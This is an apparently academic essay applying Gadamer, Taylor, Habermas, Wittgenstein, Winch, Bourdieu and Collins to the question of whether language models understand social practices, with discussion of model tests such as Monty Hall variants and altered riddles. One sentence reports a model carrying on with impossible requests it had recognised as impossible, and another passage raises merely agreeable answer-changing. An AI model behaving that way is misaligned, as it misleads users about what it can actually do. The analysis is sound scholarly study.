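### Prejudgments and horizons

Gadamer (1960), in *Truth and Method*, points out that a reader always begins with expectations. Before the student had read a word, she assumed that the letter would concern people whom both correspondents knew, that families worry about their members, and that enthusiasm was a good thing. These assumptions came to her with her language and upbringing. Gadamer calls them prejudices in the literal sense of prejudgments, meaning judgments that a person brings to a matter before examining everything that bears on it. Such judgments may well be true.

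Without any prejudgments she would have understood nothing. A reader with no idea what a family is, or why anyone would fret about a relative's religion, could not interpret the sentence at all, rightly or wrongly. Gadamer therefore thought Enlightenment writers were wrong to hope to clear away every prejudice, and he accused them of being prejudiced against prejudice itself. He did not think inherited assumptions are generally sound, and he wrote that hidden ones can make people deaf to what a tradition has to tell them. But people cannot sort the good assumptions from the bad in advance, because so many go unnoticed.

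The sorting happens when somebody else's words don't fit our assumptions. The student noticed what she had assumed about enthusiasm only because the letter made no sense on that assumption. A good dictionary would have given her the right meaning of the word, but Gadamer also asks her to consider whether the writer was right about something. The writer takes it for granted that a strong inner conviction is no evidence of truth and may be a symptom. The student lives in a society where employers advertise for enthusiasm, and she has always admired people who are sure of themselves. If she only records the remark as a belief of 1740, she doesn't put her own view at risk, and in Gadamer's view she has not yet taken the writer's claim seriously. She has to test her own view against the writer's rather than simply adopt it. Gadamer's translators, Joel Weinsheimer and Donald Marshall, point out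 that the German word for understanding is close to the word for coming to an agreement. They explain that, for Gadamer, one person always comes to an understanding with another about something, which in this case is whether strong conviction is evidence of truth.

A horizon is all that a person can see and ask from a particular historical standpoint. The student's horizon includes psychiatry and motivational speakers, while the letter-writer's includes a civil war that many people blamed on religious zeal. Suppose the student comes to ask, about both the field preacher and the motivational speaker, when, if ever, the strength of someone's conviction should count in its favour. Neither she nor the writer could have asked the question in that form beforehand. Gadamer calls this a fusion of horizons, and he holds that all understanding is of this kind. He adds that the two horizons were never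 really separate. The student's word descends from the writer's, and she may have inherited some of her unease about fanatics from people who thought as the writer did.

It follows that everyone understands from some standpoint. If the student set out to examine all her prejudgments at once, she would need some idea of what to look for and what would count as a fault, and those ideas would be prejudgments too. She can question any one of them, but only while relying on the rest. Following a method does not remove this reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)* stresses that Gadamer objected only to the idea that scientific method covers everything, not to the method itself. A method can discipline how a historian handles evidence, but he must first find some questions worth asking, and his sense of what is worth asking comes from his own time. Gadamer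 compares historians who forget this to propagandists who present statistics as self-explanatory, when everything depends on whether the questions behind the figures were legitimate.

He denied that any reading could be the last. People in each age bring their own questions to a text, and so they understand it, he wrote, "in a different way, if we understand at all". He did not conclude that one reading is as good as another. The student's first reading was wrong, and the rest of the letter gave her the means to find out.

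Gadamer did not think that understanding is mainly reconstruction, which complicates the question of whether an outsider can reconstruct what participants understand. One of his models was the judge, who understands an old statute by working out what it requires in the case at hand. A judge who knew exactly what the legislators had in mind but could not apply the statute to the case would not fully understand it. By this standard, interpreters converse with the people they study but need not take part in their practices, so the student does not have to join Mr Hall's congregation.

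### Votes and bargains

Gadamer wrote mainly about texts, but the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a related argument about social science. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor (1971) disagreed with political scientists who wanted to build on what he calls brute data, meaning observations that nobody could dispute by offering a different interpretation. They could count votes, or how many people agreed with a statement on a questionnaire. They treated what politics meant to people as a fact about the beliefs and values of individuals, which they could record with questionnaires. Taylor thought this approach left out some of the most important meanings, because these do not belong to individuals.

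When people mark slips of paper and put them in a box to be counted, they are voting only if the count decides something and they distinguish valid votes from invalid ones. To do that, they must also distinguish a real choice from a forced or counterfeit one. People in a society without that distinction between choices could go through the same motions, but they would not be voting. Taylor compares this to chess, which the philosopher John Searle had used to explain what he called constitutive rules. Without the rule for the queen's move, people would just be pushing pieces of wood around a board. Taylor adds that a practice can depend in the same way on distinctions that people draw in the language they use to carry it on, but that nobody has ever laid down as rules.

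Taylor's longer example is bargaining, which North Americans think of as something that separate parties do, each with its own aims and free to walk away. They may make an offer, break off talks, or bargain in bad faith. Taylor contrasts this with reports of the traditional Japanese village, where social life rested on unanimous decision. Villagers discussed and adjusted their differences, but if two parties had openly pressed opposed aims and tried to outvote each other or force a settlement, the others would have thought that the consensus had broken down. Taylor argues that the villagers lacked the practice of bargaining as well as the word. In this respect bargaining differs from the heavens, which were the same for people who had never heard of Newton. He admits that his picture of the village is simplified, but the argument requires only that such a village could exist.

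Taylor calls meanings of this kind intersubjective and distinguishes them from agreement. When he wrote, many young people were attacking the whole idea of a society that runs on negotiation, but they understood what they were rejecting because they had grown up with it. He suggests that the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter partly because each side fully understood the other. A survey can measure how many people are for or against something, but it presupposes the shared practice that makes both sides' answers intelligible. If a researcher had asked the Japanese villagers to rate their willingness to compromise in negotiations from one to five, they would probably have circled a number. But comparing their average with Detroit's would have been worthless, however carefully the researcher had drawn the sample. Taylor thought that political scientists had made this mistake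 on a large scale. They compared all societies by functions such as "interest articulation", which they had modelled on a bargaining culture, and so concluded that the North Atlantic countries were the most politically developed.

He also distinguishes attitudes that many people happen to share from aims they hold in common, another difference that surveys miss. Almost everyone in a society may be susceptible to the same type of beauty without anyone but market researchers knowing it. In Quebec, by contrast, people refer in public debate to the survival of a French-speaking identity as something they want together, even when they disagree sharply about what it requires.

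Language models also represent practices from outside, but Taylor's argument works less well against them than against surveys. If people draw the distinctions that make up bargaining in the language they bargain in, then contracts, minutes of meetings and novels about strikes will be full of those distinctions. A model that learns from such texts learns "offer", "bad faith" and "walk out" in relation to one another. It might also cope with a difficulty Taylor raises about emotion words. He observes that nobody can explain shame without mentioning shameful situations and the wish to hide, or explain this sort of hiding, as opposed to hiding from a gunman, without mentioning shame. Newcomers therefore have no neutral place to start. But a network does not need to define one of these words first, because it adjusts its representations of all of them together.

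Taylor has an answer available. He mentions children in missionary schools who absorb the norms of a foreign society. For these children the norms are mere ideals, he says, because nothing in their own social relations corresponds to them, and a language model might be an extreme case of such a pupil. However, he also says that people can catch on to a foreign way of life only by getting into it somehow, "if only in imagination", and with this phrase he concedes a good deal. Novelists and historians imagine their way into other lives without leaving the library. Whether a model does anything comparable is a different question from whether it has ever sat at a bargaining table. (Taylor's separate claim, that human affairs resist prediction, does not depend on any of this.)

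For Taylor, an interpretation succeeds if it makes sense of what people do, but what makes sense to a judge depends on the judge's other interpretations. He accepted that if two judges disagree about those, they have nothing further to appeal to. This is awkward for anyone who wants to test a machine, because whoever judges a model's account of a strike or a funeral is in the same position. It is one reason *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) can treat the evaluation of generative AI as itself a hermeneutic problem.

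### Hermeneutics for and against machines

When computer scientists first took up hermeneutics, they saw it as a help as well as a warning. In a 1986 MIT memo, Mallery and colleagues argued that the tradition could contribute to translation and to the design of language-processing programs. They discussed a computer-assisted technique, by Alker, Lehnert and Schneider, for coding the emotional structure of stories, and a system that two of the memo's authors were building. The difficulty for any such project was supplying the prejudgments, which programmers still had to write by hand.

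Thomas Gordon, a lawyer who worked on AI at a German national research centre, used hermeneutics to argue against Winograd and Flores in *Artificial Intelligence* (Gordon, 1992). Winograd and Flores had argued that words have no fixed meaning apart from a context. Gordon accepts this and applies it to the word "intelligence". If that word has no context-free meaning, nobody can prove in the abstract that machines will never be intelligent. Winograd and Flores had themselves relied on a fixed meaning when they took intelligence to be human intelligence. Gordon would rather judge AI systems one at a time, as courts judge cases. Legislators write "reasonable cause" into a statute without defining it, because they cannot foresee every case, and leave judges to work out what it covers. Gordon thinks a program that makes decisions affecting people's rights should give arguments for them, and the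 people affected should be able to challenge the decisions in something like a legal hearing.

He is right about the word "intelligence", but the more specific complaints still hold. A program whose answer to a thirsty person is about the water in an eggplant has not helped that person, however we define the word.

The word "understanding" calls for the same caution, and it plays a large part in the most direct Gadamerian argument about language models. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* summarises a 2024 article in which Phillip Pinell argues that these models have not acquired natural language. On his reading of Gadamer, language is more than grammar, because people engage with the world through it and hand down a tradition in it. He finds that the models lack genuine understanding, a grounding in the world, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Whether they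 lack genuine understanding is the point in dispute, so the argument has to rest on the other three.

Grounding in the world seems less decisive when the subject is a text from the past. The student knew the world of 1740 only through documents, although she had a family of her own for comparison and a model does not. A model has also absorbed more of the tradition's texts than any scholar. Gadamer would reply that a tradition is more than its texts, since people also produce it by understanding what they inherit and carrying it further. Models do affect what people go on to read and write, but influence alone does not make them participants in the tradition, since even a misprint can have that effect without taking a position that anyone could dispute.

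The last of the four, the community of discourse, seems the best. Its members can tell a speaker she is wrong, and they expect her to defend what she said or take it back. Monti, who draws on Habermas and Taylor, argues that chatbots influence their users' decisions without reciprocity, because they perform communication without being partners in it.

*Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* (2025) argues that people who expect AI to replace doctors assume that propositions can capture knowledge without loss of meaning. A doctor understands a patient through inherited judgments, through dialogue that may challenge those judgments, and through having a body like the patient's. The paper accepts that AI can help doctors, but argues that it is inherently limited in taking a history, examining the patient, reasoning to a diagnosis and negotiating a treatment plan.

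Of the four examples, diagnosis supports the argument least, because case records are plentiful and a network can learn from them what experts never put into words, as Deep Blue did from grandmasters' games. Negotiating treatment supports it much better. *Medical futility and the ethics of continuing treatment* describes a patient, Ms M., who chose high-risk surgery that was not the best option by the standards of evidence-based medicine. A doctor may consider such an operation futile because of the risk, while the patient sees it as a last chance to repair a relationship or finish something important. Ms M.'s doctors came to see the operation as part of how she was living with her approaching death, and they respected her choice without having to give up their own values.

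A language model could probably state Ms M.'s reasons once she had given them, and might guess them beforehand. The Gadamerian objection is that it would have no judgment of its own about futility to put at risk. This is hard to assess, because models do change their answers when a user objects. A conversation usually leaves the weights set in training unchanged, so whatever the model inherited from its texts is the same afterwards, but companies could run their models differently. It would be more informative to test whether a model changes its reading for good reasons, by raising sound and unsound objections to its reading of Ms M.'s case and recording which ones changed it. If both kinds did, the model would merely be agreeable, but if only the sound ones did, it would be doing some of what Gadamer expects of a partner in conversation, even if it did not care what happened to Ms M.

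### Distance

Gadamer gives little support to the view that outsiders cannot understand, because he thinks every interpreter starts partly outside. The student, for example, began with the wrong idea of enthusiasm and got past it. Gadamer calls the closed horizon of a culture an abstraction, since horizons move as people do. He also counts distance in time as an advantage, because it lets local and limited prejudices die away and makes the more fruitful ones easier to recognise. If distance from a practice does not prevent understanding, and sometimes helps, then a machine's distance alone does not rule out its understanding the practice.

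Gadamer's defenders can answer that he meant a distance filled by tradition. In the years between the student and the letter, generations of people had handed down a language, a religion and a habit of writing to relatives. The student also brought her own horizon, and Gadamer insists that nobody can enter into another situation without one. An interpreter may therefore be far from what she interprets, but she must still have a historical situation of her own.

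A language model may have a standpoint of its own. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, calls the statistical make-up of a model's training text a distorted analogue of the historical consciousness that Gadamer ascribed to interpreters. Some evidence supports the comparison. Zaghouani cites experiments in which Naous and colleagues had models complete Arabic sentences about food, drink and people's names. The models supplied Western items disproportionately often, even when developers had adapted them to Arabic. This bias came from what other people had written and was present before the models received the sentences. It is therefore close to a hidden prejudgment in Gadamer's sense, a judgment made before the case has been examined. This counts against the view, shared by some admirers and some critics of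 language models, that a model is a neutral instrument with no standpoint.

But an interpreter needs more than a standpoint. The French officers who imprisoned the trader Cohen in Geertz's story had bodies, a tradition, a community of discourse and Cohen's own explanation of the sheep. They misunderstood him because they let nothing he said change what they already believed about traders and rebels. Gadamer's account explains their failure better than any list of what an interpreter must possess, because the officers possessed everything on such a list. If his account is right, the important question about a machine is also whether anything it hears can correct it.

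### What participants cannot see

In a dispute with Gadamer that began in the late 1960s, the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas raised a different worry. If people always understand from within a tradition, they may be unable to find out that it deceives them. They may agree because some of them depend on others, and still sincerely believe that they agreed freely. According to The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, Habermas feared that social science would fall under the control of whoever wins the debates, and that Gadamer's trust in common sense amounted to defending traditional prejudices. Habermas wanted social scientists to be able to step back and explain why a conversation goes the way it does. He took psychoanalysis as a model because an analyst explains a symptom by causes that the patient cannot see.

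Taylor's example of voting can illustrate the point. Suppose the tenants of a large estate vote in public, and nearly all vote for the landlord's candidate. They say they chose freely, and the landlord agrees. An outsider compares the poll book with the rent rolls and finds that tenants whose leases come up for renewal every year vote with the landlord far more often than tenants who hold their farms for life. She also finds that several tenants who voted against his candidate lost their farms within months. By treating the votes as data, she has learned something about the election that the participants did not see, or had reason not to see.

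Gadamer replied that a critic of prejudices must also criticise the prejudice against prejudice, and that some inherited prejudices are true. He thought that trying to get beyond language through a method carried its own dangers. He also objected to the comparison with psychoanalysis, because a patient goes to an analyst for help, whereas nobody has asked the social critic to treat a whole society. Ambord (2022), in *The Hermeneutics of Tradition*, defends Gadamer by arguing that people choose how to take up a tradition, so they can be faithful to it and still criticise it.

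The estate example partly supports both Gadamer and Habermas. The rent rolls show only that votes correlate with leases. To call this coercion, the outsider needs the distinction between a free choice and a forced one. She takes that distinction from the practice of voting, which she shares with the tenants, as Gadamer would have expected. But the tenants already had the distinction and failed to apply it to themselves, and it took an outsider with the rent rolls to show that it applied. Habermas was right about this, and an account of a practice limited to what its participants understand would miss something true.

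This helps outsiders in general more than it helps language models. The outsider on the estate corrected the tenants' understanding rather than reconstructing it, since a faithful reconstruction would have included their mistake. A model that had learned about the election from the tenants' letters might easily repeat the mistake, because the letters would describe the vote as free. To do better, it would have to detect what the tenants avoided writing about, or be given the rent rolls.

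## Rules, practices and the knowledge a community does not state

The tenants had reasons to leave things out of their letters, but Wittgenstein argued that people leave something out even when they try to write down everything, because a written rule doesn't include the knowledge of how to apply it. The philosopher Peter Winch applied this argument to social science. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu added that people act without knowing how things will turn out, whereas an observer usually builds a model afterwards. More recently, the British sociologist Harry Collins has used the same reasoning to predict what language models will get wrong, and some of his predictions are specific enough to test.

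### Continuing a series

Wittgenstein's example in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is an arithmetic lesson. A pupil has learned to write out series of numbers on instruction. Told "+2", he correctly writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher tells him to look at how he began, the pupil points to the series and answers, "But I went on in the same way!" (quoted in Ginsborg, *Wittgenstein on Going On*).

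He may be right. Suppose he has been following the rule "add 2 to any number below 1000, and 4 to any number from 1000 up". The 501 numbers he wrote up to 1000 fit that rule as well as they fit the teacher's. A longer run of examples would not help, because there is always another rule that fits every example and then diverges. For example, the formulas 2n and 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) both start with 2, 4, 6, 8, because the added product is zero for the first four values of n. The fifth number is 10 for the first formula and 34 for the second.

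The Dreyfus brothers used only this part of the argument when they doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. Wittgenstein went further, because the teacher in his example also states the rule. The pupil hears "add 2" and interprets it in his own way. If the teacher explains that he should always write the next number but one, he may interpret "next but one" in the same odd way once he passes 1000. The pupil has to interpret each new explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. The encyclopedia article *Wittgenstein* connects the paradox with his later emphasis on our "ungrounded way of acting". Someone asked why 1002 comes after 1000 soon runs out of reasons and goes on as her teachers trained her to.

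For Wittgenstein, 1002 correctly follows 1000 under the rule "add 2" because following a rule is a practice that rests on people's agreement in a form of life, meaning the shared activities within which words and rules have their meaning. He distinguished this from agreement in opinion. Philosophers still disagree about how social the practice has to be. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), held that nothing in a person's mind or past settles which rule he means, so we can call him right or wrong only as a member of a community that checks him. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that a castaway who counts regularly and corrects his own slips is also following rules.

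A machine can still get the series right. A pocket calculator gives 1002 because its designers meant it to, and its owner would consider it faulty if it gave 1004, so the standard comes from people. A language model also writes 1002, but it is more like the pupil because it has learned from a finite number of examples and from correction. Wittgenstein's argument does count against the hope that a complete set of written rules could sustain a practice on its own, which was roughly the programme of early AI. Whether a model that continues the series as we do is thereby following the rule depends on what else following a rule requires, and more numbers from the model won't settle that question.

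### Whether two acts are the same

The pupil's defence depended on the word "same", and Winch noticed that social scientists depend on it too. Anyone who looks for regularities must first decide which events are of the same kind. A chemist decides this by the standards of chemistry, but the people a sociologist studies have their own standards for what counts as doing the same thing again. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch took an example from the Gospel of Luke, in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men and a tax collector begs God for mercy. An observer might see two men addressing God in a temple and record both as praying. Winch wrote that whether the Pharisee was really praying is a religious question, which nobody can answer without knowing what religious people count as prayer.

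His best-known case is the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the late 1920s. A Zande man who suspects that a neighbour is bewitching him may consult the poison oracle. An operator gives poison to a chicken while putting a question to the oracle, and the chicken's death or survival is the answer. A second test on another chicken should then confirm the verdict by giving the opposite result, but sometimes it does not. *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), as quoted in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), reports that the Azande agree that such a failure needs explaining, but explain it by other mystical notions, such as a broken taboo or witchcraft directed at the oracle itself.

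Evans-Pritchard also found what looked like a contradiction. The Azande believe that witchcraft is a substance in the belly, which a man inherits from his father and which an autopsy can reveal. Zande clans descend through the male line, so one positive autopsy ought to make every man in the clan a witch. The Azande saw the sense of this argument when Evans-Pritchard put it to them, but they did not accept the conclusion and weren't much interested in the problem.

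According to Overing's *Introduction*, Evans-Pritchard held that Zande beliefs are logical but mistaken. Winch replied in his 1964 article on the Azande that they were not doing science, so they could not be doing it badly. In a passage quoted in *Synopsis of Winch*, he attributes the misunderstanding to the European, "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". The blog post *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) argues that Winch was not criticising Evans-Pritchard simply for disagreeing with the Azande, and this seems right. Winch objected to the standard by which Evans-Pritchard judged their beliefs. On Winch's reading, a Zande rite for the crops may be a way of coming to terms with the fact that crops fail whatever one does. If so, the rite and an agronomist's trial of fertiliser are not attempts at the same thing.

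Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher who had already criticised Winch's book, answered the article in 1967 with an argument about translation. King James VI of Scotland believed in witches and wrote a book about them. A modern sceptic says there are none. If the sceptic's sentence does not deny what the king asserted, then "witch" is a bad translation of the king's word, and the same is true of the Zande word. So an outsider who has no way to say that the Azande are wrong has not managed to say what they believe.

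MacIntyre also thought that a community's standards may have stopped making sense. His example in *After Virtue* (1981) is the word "taboo". Captain Cook's sailors were surprised that Polynesian men and women would not eat together, and when they asked why, they learned little more than that it was taboo. MacIntyre suspected that the islanders did not know the reason either, because they had lost the beliefs that once made sense of the rule. He noted that King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii some forty years later with hardly any social consequences.

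On the whole MacIntyre has the better of this exchange. A later article, also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, adds the complaint that followers of Wittgenstein have used the idea of a language game, a use of words with its own rules, to put religion beyond outside criticism. But Winch's more modest point survives, that nobody can say whether the oracle contradicted itself without knowing what the Azande count as asking it the same question twice, rather than merely poisoning two chickens. A program that sorted films of Zande life by the movements in them would not discover this. A language model is better placed because it learns categories from people's words, though here the words are largely those of Evans-Pritchard, who wrote in English for Europeans. The model has probably learned both the reading Winch objected to and his objection.

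### A gift returned too soon

Bourdieu did fieldwork among the Kabyle, Berber-speaking farmers in Algeria, around 1960. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972) he argued that an observer who has all the categories right may still misrepresent what people are doing by leaving out time.

Earlier anthropologists had described the exchange of gifts as a cycle in which people must give, accept and give back. A diagram of it has one arrow from A to B and another from B to A. Suppose a farmer brings his neighbour a basket of figs, and an hour later the neighbour brings him an identical basket. This fits the diagram, but it is an insult, because the neighbour has treated the figs as a debt to get rid of. If the neighbour gives nothing back for two years, he is ungrateful. A good return is a different gift, made after a decent interval. Until then the farmer does not know whether it will come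 and cannot ask. Without that uncertainty the figs would be a loan. The diagram leaves the uncertainty out because the anthropologist draws the second arrow after the return has taken place.

Bourdieu compared such a model to a map, which shows every route at once from no particular position, and which a stranger needs because he lacks a resident's sense of the way. He had made such a model himself when he asked farmers for the names, dates and rites of the periods of the farming year and tried to combine their answers in a single calendar. The more answers he collected, the more they conflicted. The conflicts mattered only to someone who wanted to see the whole year at once. The farmers had never needed to reconcile them, because each farmer wanted to know things like whether it was time to plough.

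Bourdieu did not think the observer's model was false. Gifts do tend to balance in the long run, and the Kabyle had an interest in not saying so. He describes a mason who, in about 1955, skipped the meal that a family traditionally gives the mason when he finishes their house, and asked for 200 francs instead. This caused a scandal, although the mason had only said aloud what an economist would have said about the meal. So the outsider, like the woman with the rent rolls, sees something that participants hide from themselves. The mistake is to then suppose that this pattern guides the participants.

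A modeller can answer that delay is a variable like any other. Bourdieu could reply that if everybody knew that a gift of figs called for a return within thirty days, the return would be an instalment. But the modeller can represent a range of delays instead of a fixed date, along with what each delay does to the friendship and what each neighbour can and can't know at the time. Bourdieu's objection is therefore strong against diagrams and calendars but much weaker against models that unfold in time. A language model at least works in sequence, unlike a map, since it produces each word before the later ones exist, and many novels describe a favour returned too quickly. The model does not have to live through the weeks of waiting, but Bourdieu gives no clear reason to think that this experience is necessary for telling when a return would be insulting.

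### Three reasons why knowledge stays unstated

Collins has spent about 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) classifies unstated knowledge by why it is unstated.

Relational tacit knowledge is unstated only because of the relations between people, who may be keeping a secret or may not realise what someone else needs to hear. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which the laser needed in order to work. Scientists could copy the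 arrangement without understanding why it worked, and the explanation became common knowledge only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is unstated because of the limits of human bodies. People can't learn to ride a bicycle from the physics of balance, because they would fall off while working out which way to steer. If gravity were so weak that a bicycle took minutes to topple, they could follow written instructions. Collins sees no obstacle here for machines, which can do the calculation in time.

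Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it only by being socialised into the group. Riding a bicycle through city traffic requires this knowledge as well as balance, because the rider has to know what a driver's glance means and how far people in that city bend the rules. Collins (2024) writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that a person draws such knowledge from the groups around her much as a thermometer takes the temperature of the liquid it is in.

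Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had earlier contrasted a salute with a greeting. A soldier who repeats the movement of a salute has saluted again, but someone who says "Good morning, how was the weekend?" to a colleague at nine o'clock and repeats it in the same tone at five past has not greeted her twice. She will think he is joking or unwell. To keep greeting people properly, he has to adapt what he does to the circumstances, and nobody has a list of them. The number series seems to resemble a salute, because "add 2" calls for the same step every time. Wittgenstein argued that even there, what counts as "the same" depends on a practice.

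Collins used to argue that AI failed because programmers described social life from outside and wrote the description as rules. He thinks neural networks come much closer to being socialised, since they take in a society's language and can keep up as it changes. But he notes that a language model has had no early upbringing in a family, and that its developers correct its manners afterwards. He allows that machines able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day get something equivalent to that upbringing.

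### The paper the physicists did not read

Collins's evidence that experts rely on collective tacit knowledge includes a small study from 2014. A physics professor had written a paper that radically criticised the standard gravitational-wave detectors. Collins sent it to a few gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, although one said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." Asked why, they said that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the author had achieved little, and that the journal's writers mostly cited one another. They also mentioned the paper's style and called it a typical crank attack on relativity, of a sort physicists had stopped taking seriously. Collins added his own explanation, that physicists learn during their training where to direct their attention.

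Collins and Thorne infer that language models can't make such judgments the way physicists do, because physicists learn to make them by talking in small closed groups that don't include models. Collins can converse competently with these physicists, an ability he calls interactional expertise, but even he thinks he lacks something that only an apprenticeship in physics would have given him.

The list of reasons doesn't support this very well. The author's record, the journal's standing and who cites whom are all public, and a model could look them up faster than a physicist could. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but reply that physicists would not trust statistics in place of judgment, since statistics would rule out every new idea. Statistics would not obviously do that, and the physicists were themselves relying on probabilities.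 One of them said he knew he risked missing an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne's stronger point is that physicists sometimes do give a wild idea a hearing, as they did when Joseph Weber, who had earned their respect, claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone believed. A model might be worse at identifying when to make that exception. Collins and Thorne base this argument on how models get their data, not on a trial in which models and physicists judged the same papers.

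### Goats after the apocalypse

They did run a trial on an easier subject, the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers to let her switch to B. She should accept. Her first guess had a one in three chance of being right, and the host can always show her a goat, so seeing one doesn't change that chance. The chance that the car is in B is now two in three.

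In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors are made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suppose that this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had put the answer in by hand, not because the model reasoned better. But they also report that ChatGPT perfectly handled a version Collins made up, with solid doors and goats that defecate on the way into their boxes, and they say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is a bigger puzzle for them than they admit, because it seems unlikely that anyone had written about the Monty Hall problem and goat droppings, so on their account the model should have failed. They could say that the model had learned from the glass doors to look for clues to where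 the car is. But applying that to droppings is generalising, which is a good part of what people mean when they say a model has become cleverer.

The main experiment used a new scenario in which the survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant picks A, the host shows a goat in C, and she must decide whether to switch to B. Twenty language models were given this scenario in the last week of April 2025, and all 20 advised her to switch. Several mentioned the apocalypse but dismissed it. Claude remarked on the "limited resources" of such a world and added that the maths remained the same.

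Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a number of people and then asked them the same question. They received 14 replies and used ten. All ten thought a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse, since it gives milk and meat and does not need petrol. Several worked out that a contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, where the chance of a goat is two in three, but two got the odds wrong. One preferred to change to C, where the goat was already visible, which is the best answer if the rules allow it.

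The result is striking, but the experiment was small. Of the four discarded replies, two gave no reason for their choice and two disputed the original solution. Collins and Thorne admit that they may not have made it clear that they wanted explanations. If all four count as failures, people succeeded in 10 of 14 replies and the models in none of 20. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 130,000 tries. But the models' answers were hardly independent, because six of the 20 came from versions of ChatGPT and four from versions of Google's Gemini. The experiment also used only one prompt. The people had just heard the ordinary puzzle explained, so when the researcher then mentioned an apocalypse they had reason to think it mattered, whereas the models got no such hint. And "switch" isn't exactly wrong, since the survivors agreed to play a game in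 which the car is the prize, though the models did miss a consideration that most people thought worth raising.

The models are also old by now. Collins and Thorne predicted that the failure would disappear within a year or two, once people had read and discussed their paper. Nobody seems to have published a re-test of the prompt on models from 2026, and the results would be hard to interpret. If today's models mention the goat's value, Collins and Thorne could attribute this to the models having absorbed the discussion, while their critics could attribute it to better reasoning. A fairer test would give both older and newer models new puzzles that nobody has posted online.

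In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models were asked each question ten times and got 84.9% of the real riddles right, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Most of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from finding a trick that was not there. The better the models could recite a riddle from memory, the worse they did on its altered version.

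This supports what Collins and Thorne call overshadowing, in which a model gives the standard answer to an altered problem because so much has been written about the standard one. In their example, GPT-4o read that a cat was dead when it went into the box and still gave it a 50% chance of being alive. But Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach on the large majority of altered riddles and scored 91% overall, so the results do not show that models always fail on questions they have not seen before. Fascendini and colleagues also ran no model in a mode where it works through a problem before answering, and the other models might have done better that way.

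Further evidence suggests that the written record is not the whole explanation. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a question about whether to walk or drive to the car wash. With a short reasoning template as its only instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" 100 times out of 100. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it answered "drive" 6 times out of 20 with one and never with the other. The model's training texts were the same in every case. In Wu and colleagues' set of impossible requests, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but carried on anyway 44% of the time. Claude's remark about limited resources looks like the same kind of failure, because Claude had the relevant fact and did not use it.

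The gap between people and models on everyday trick questions has nearly closed. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports scores of 81.9% for Claude Fable and 83.7% for people, but the human score comes from nine volunteers, too few to support the title's claim.

### Problems nobody had solved

Collins and Thorne also make the much bolder claim that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. They add that models match a PhD student in searching the literature but not in original thought, and that models seem to get cleverer only because humans do.

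Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because nobody has written down the answers. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind. A language model writes short programs, an ordinary program scores their output, and the best programs go back to the model to be improved. One task was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the grid's edges). In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the same company that found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications,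 one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Both results appeared before Collins and Thorne's paper.

The claim about new kinds of questions holds if it is read strictly, because mathematicians had written about both problems for decades and the record lacked only these answers. The other two claims are harder to defend. Searching the literature could not have found a set of 512 points, because the literature didn't contain one. No human had supplied the set either, although people wrote the program that scored the results.

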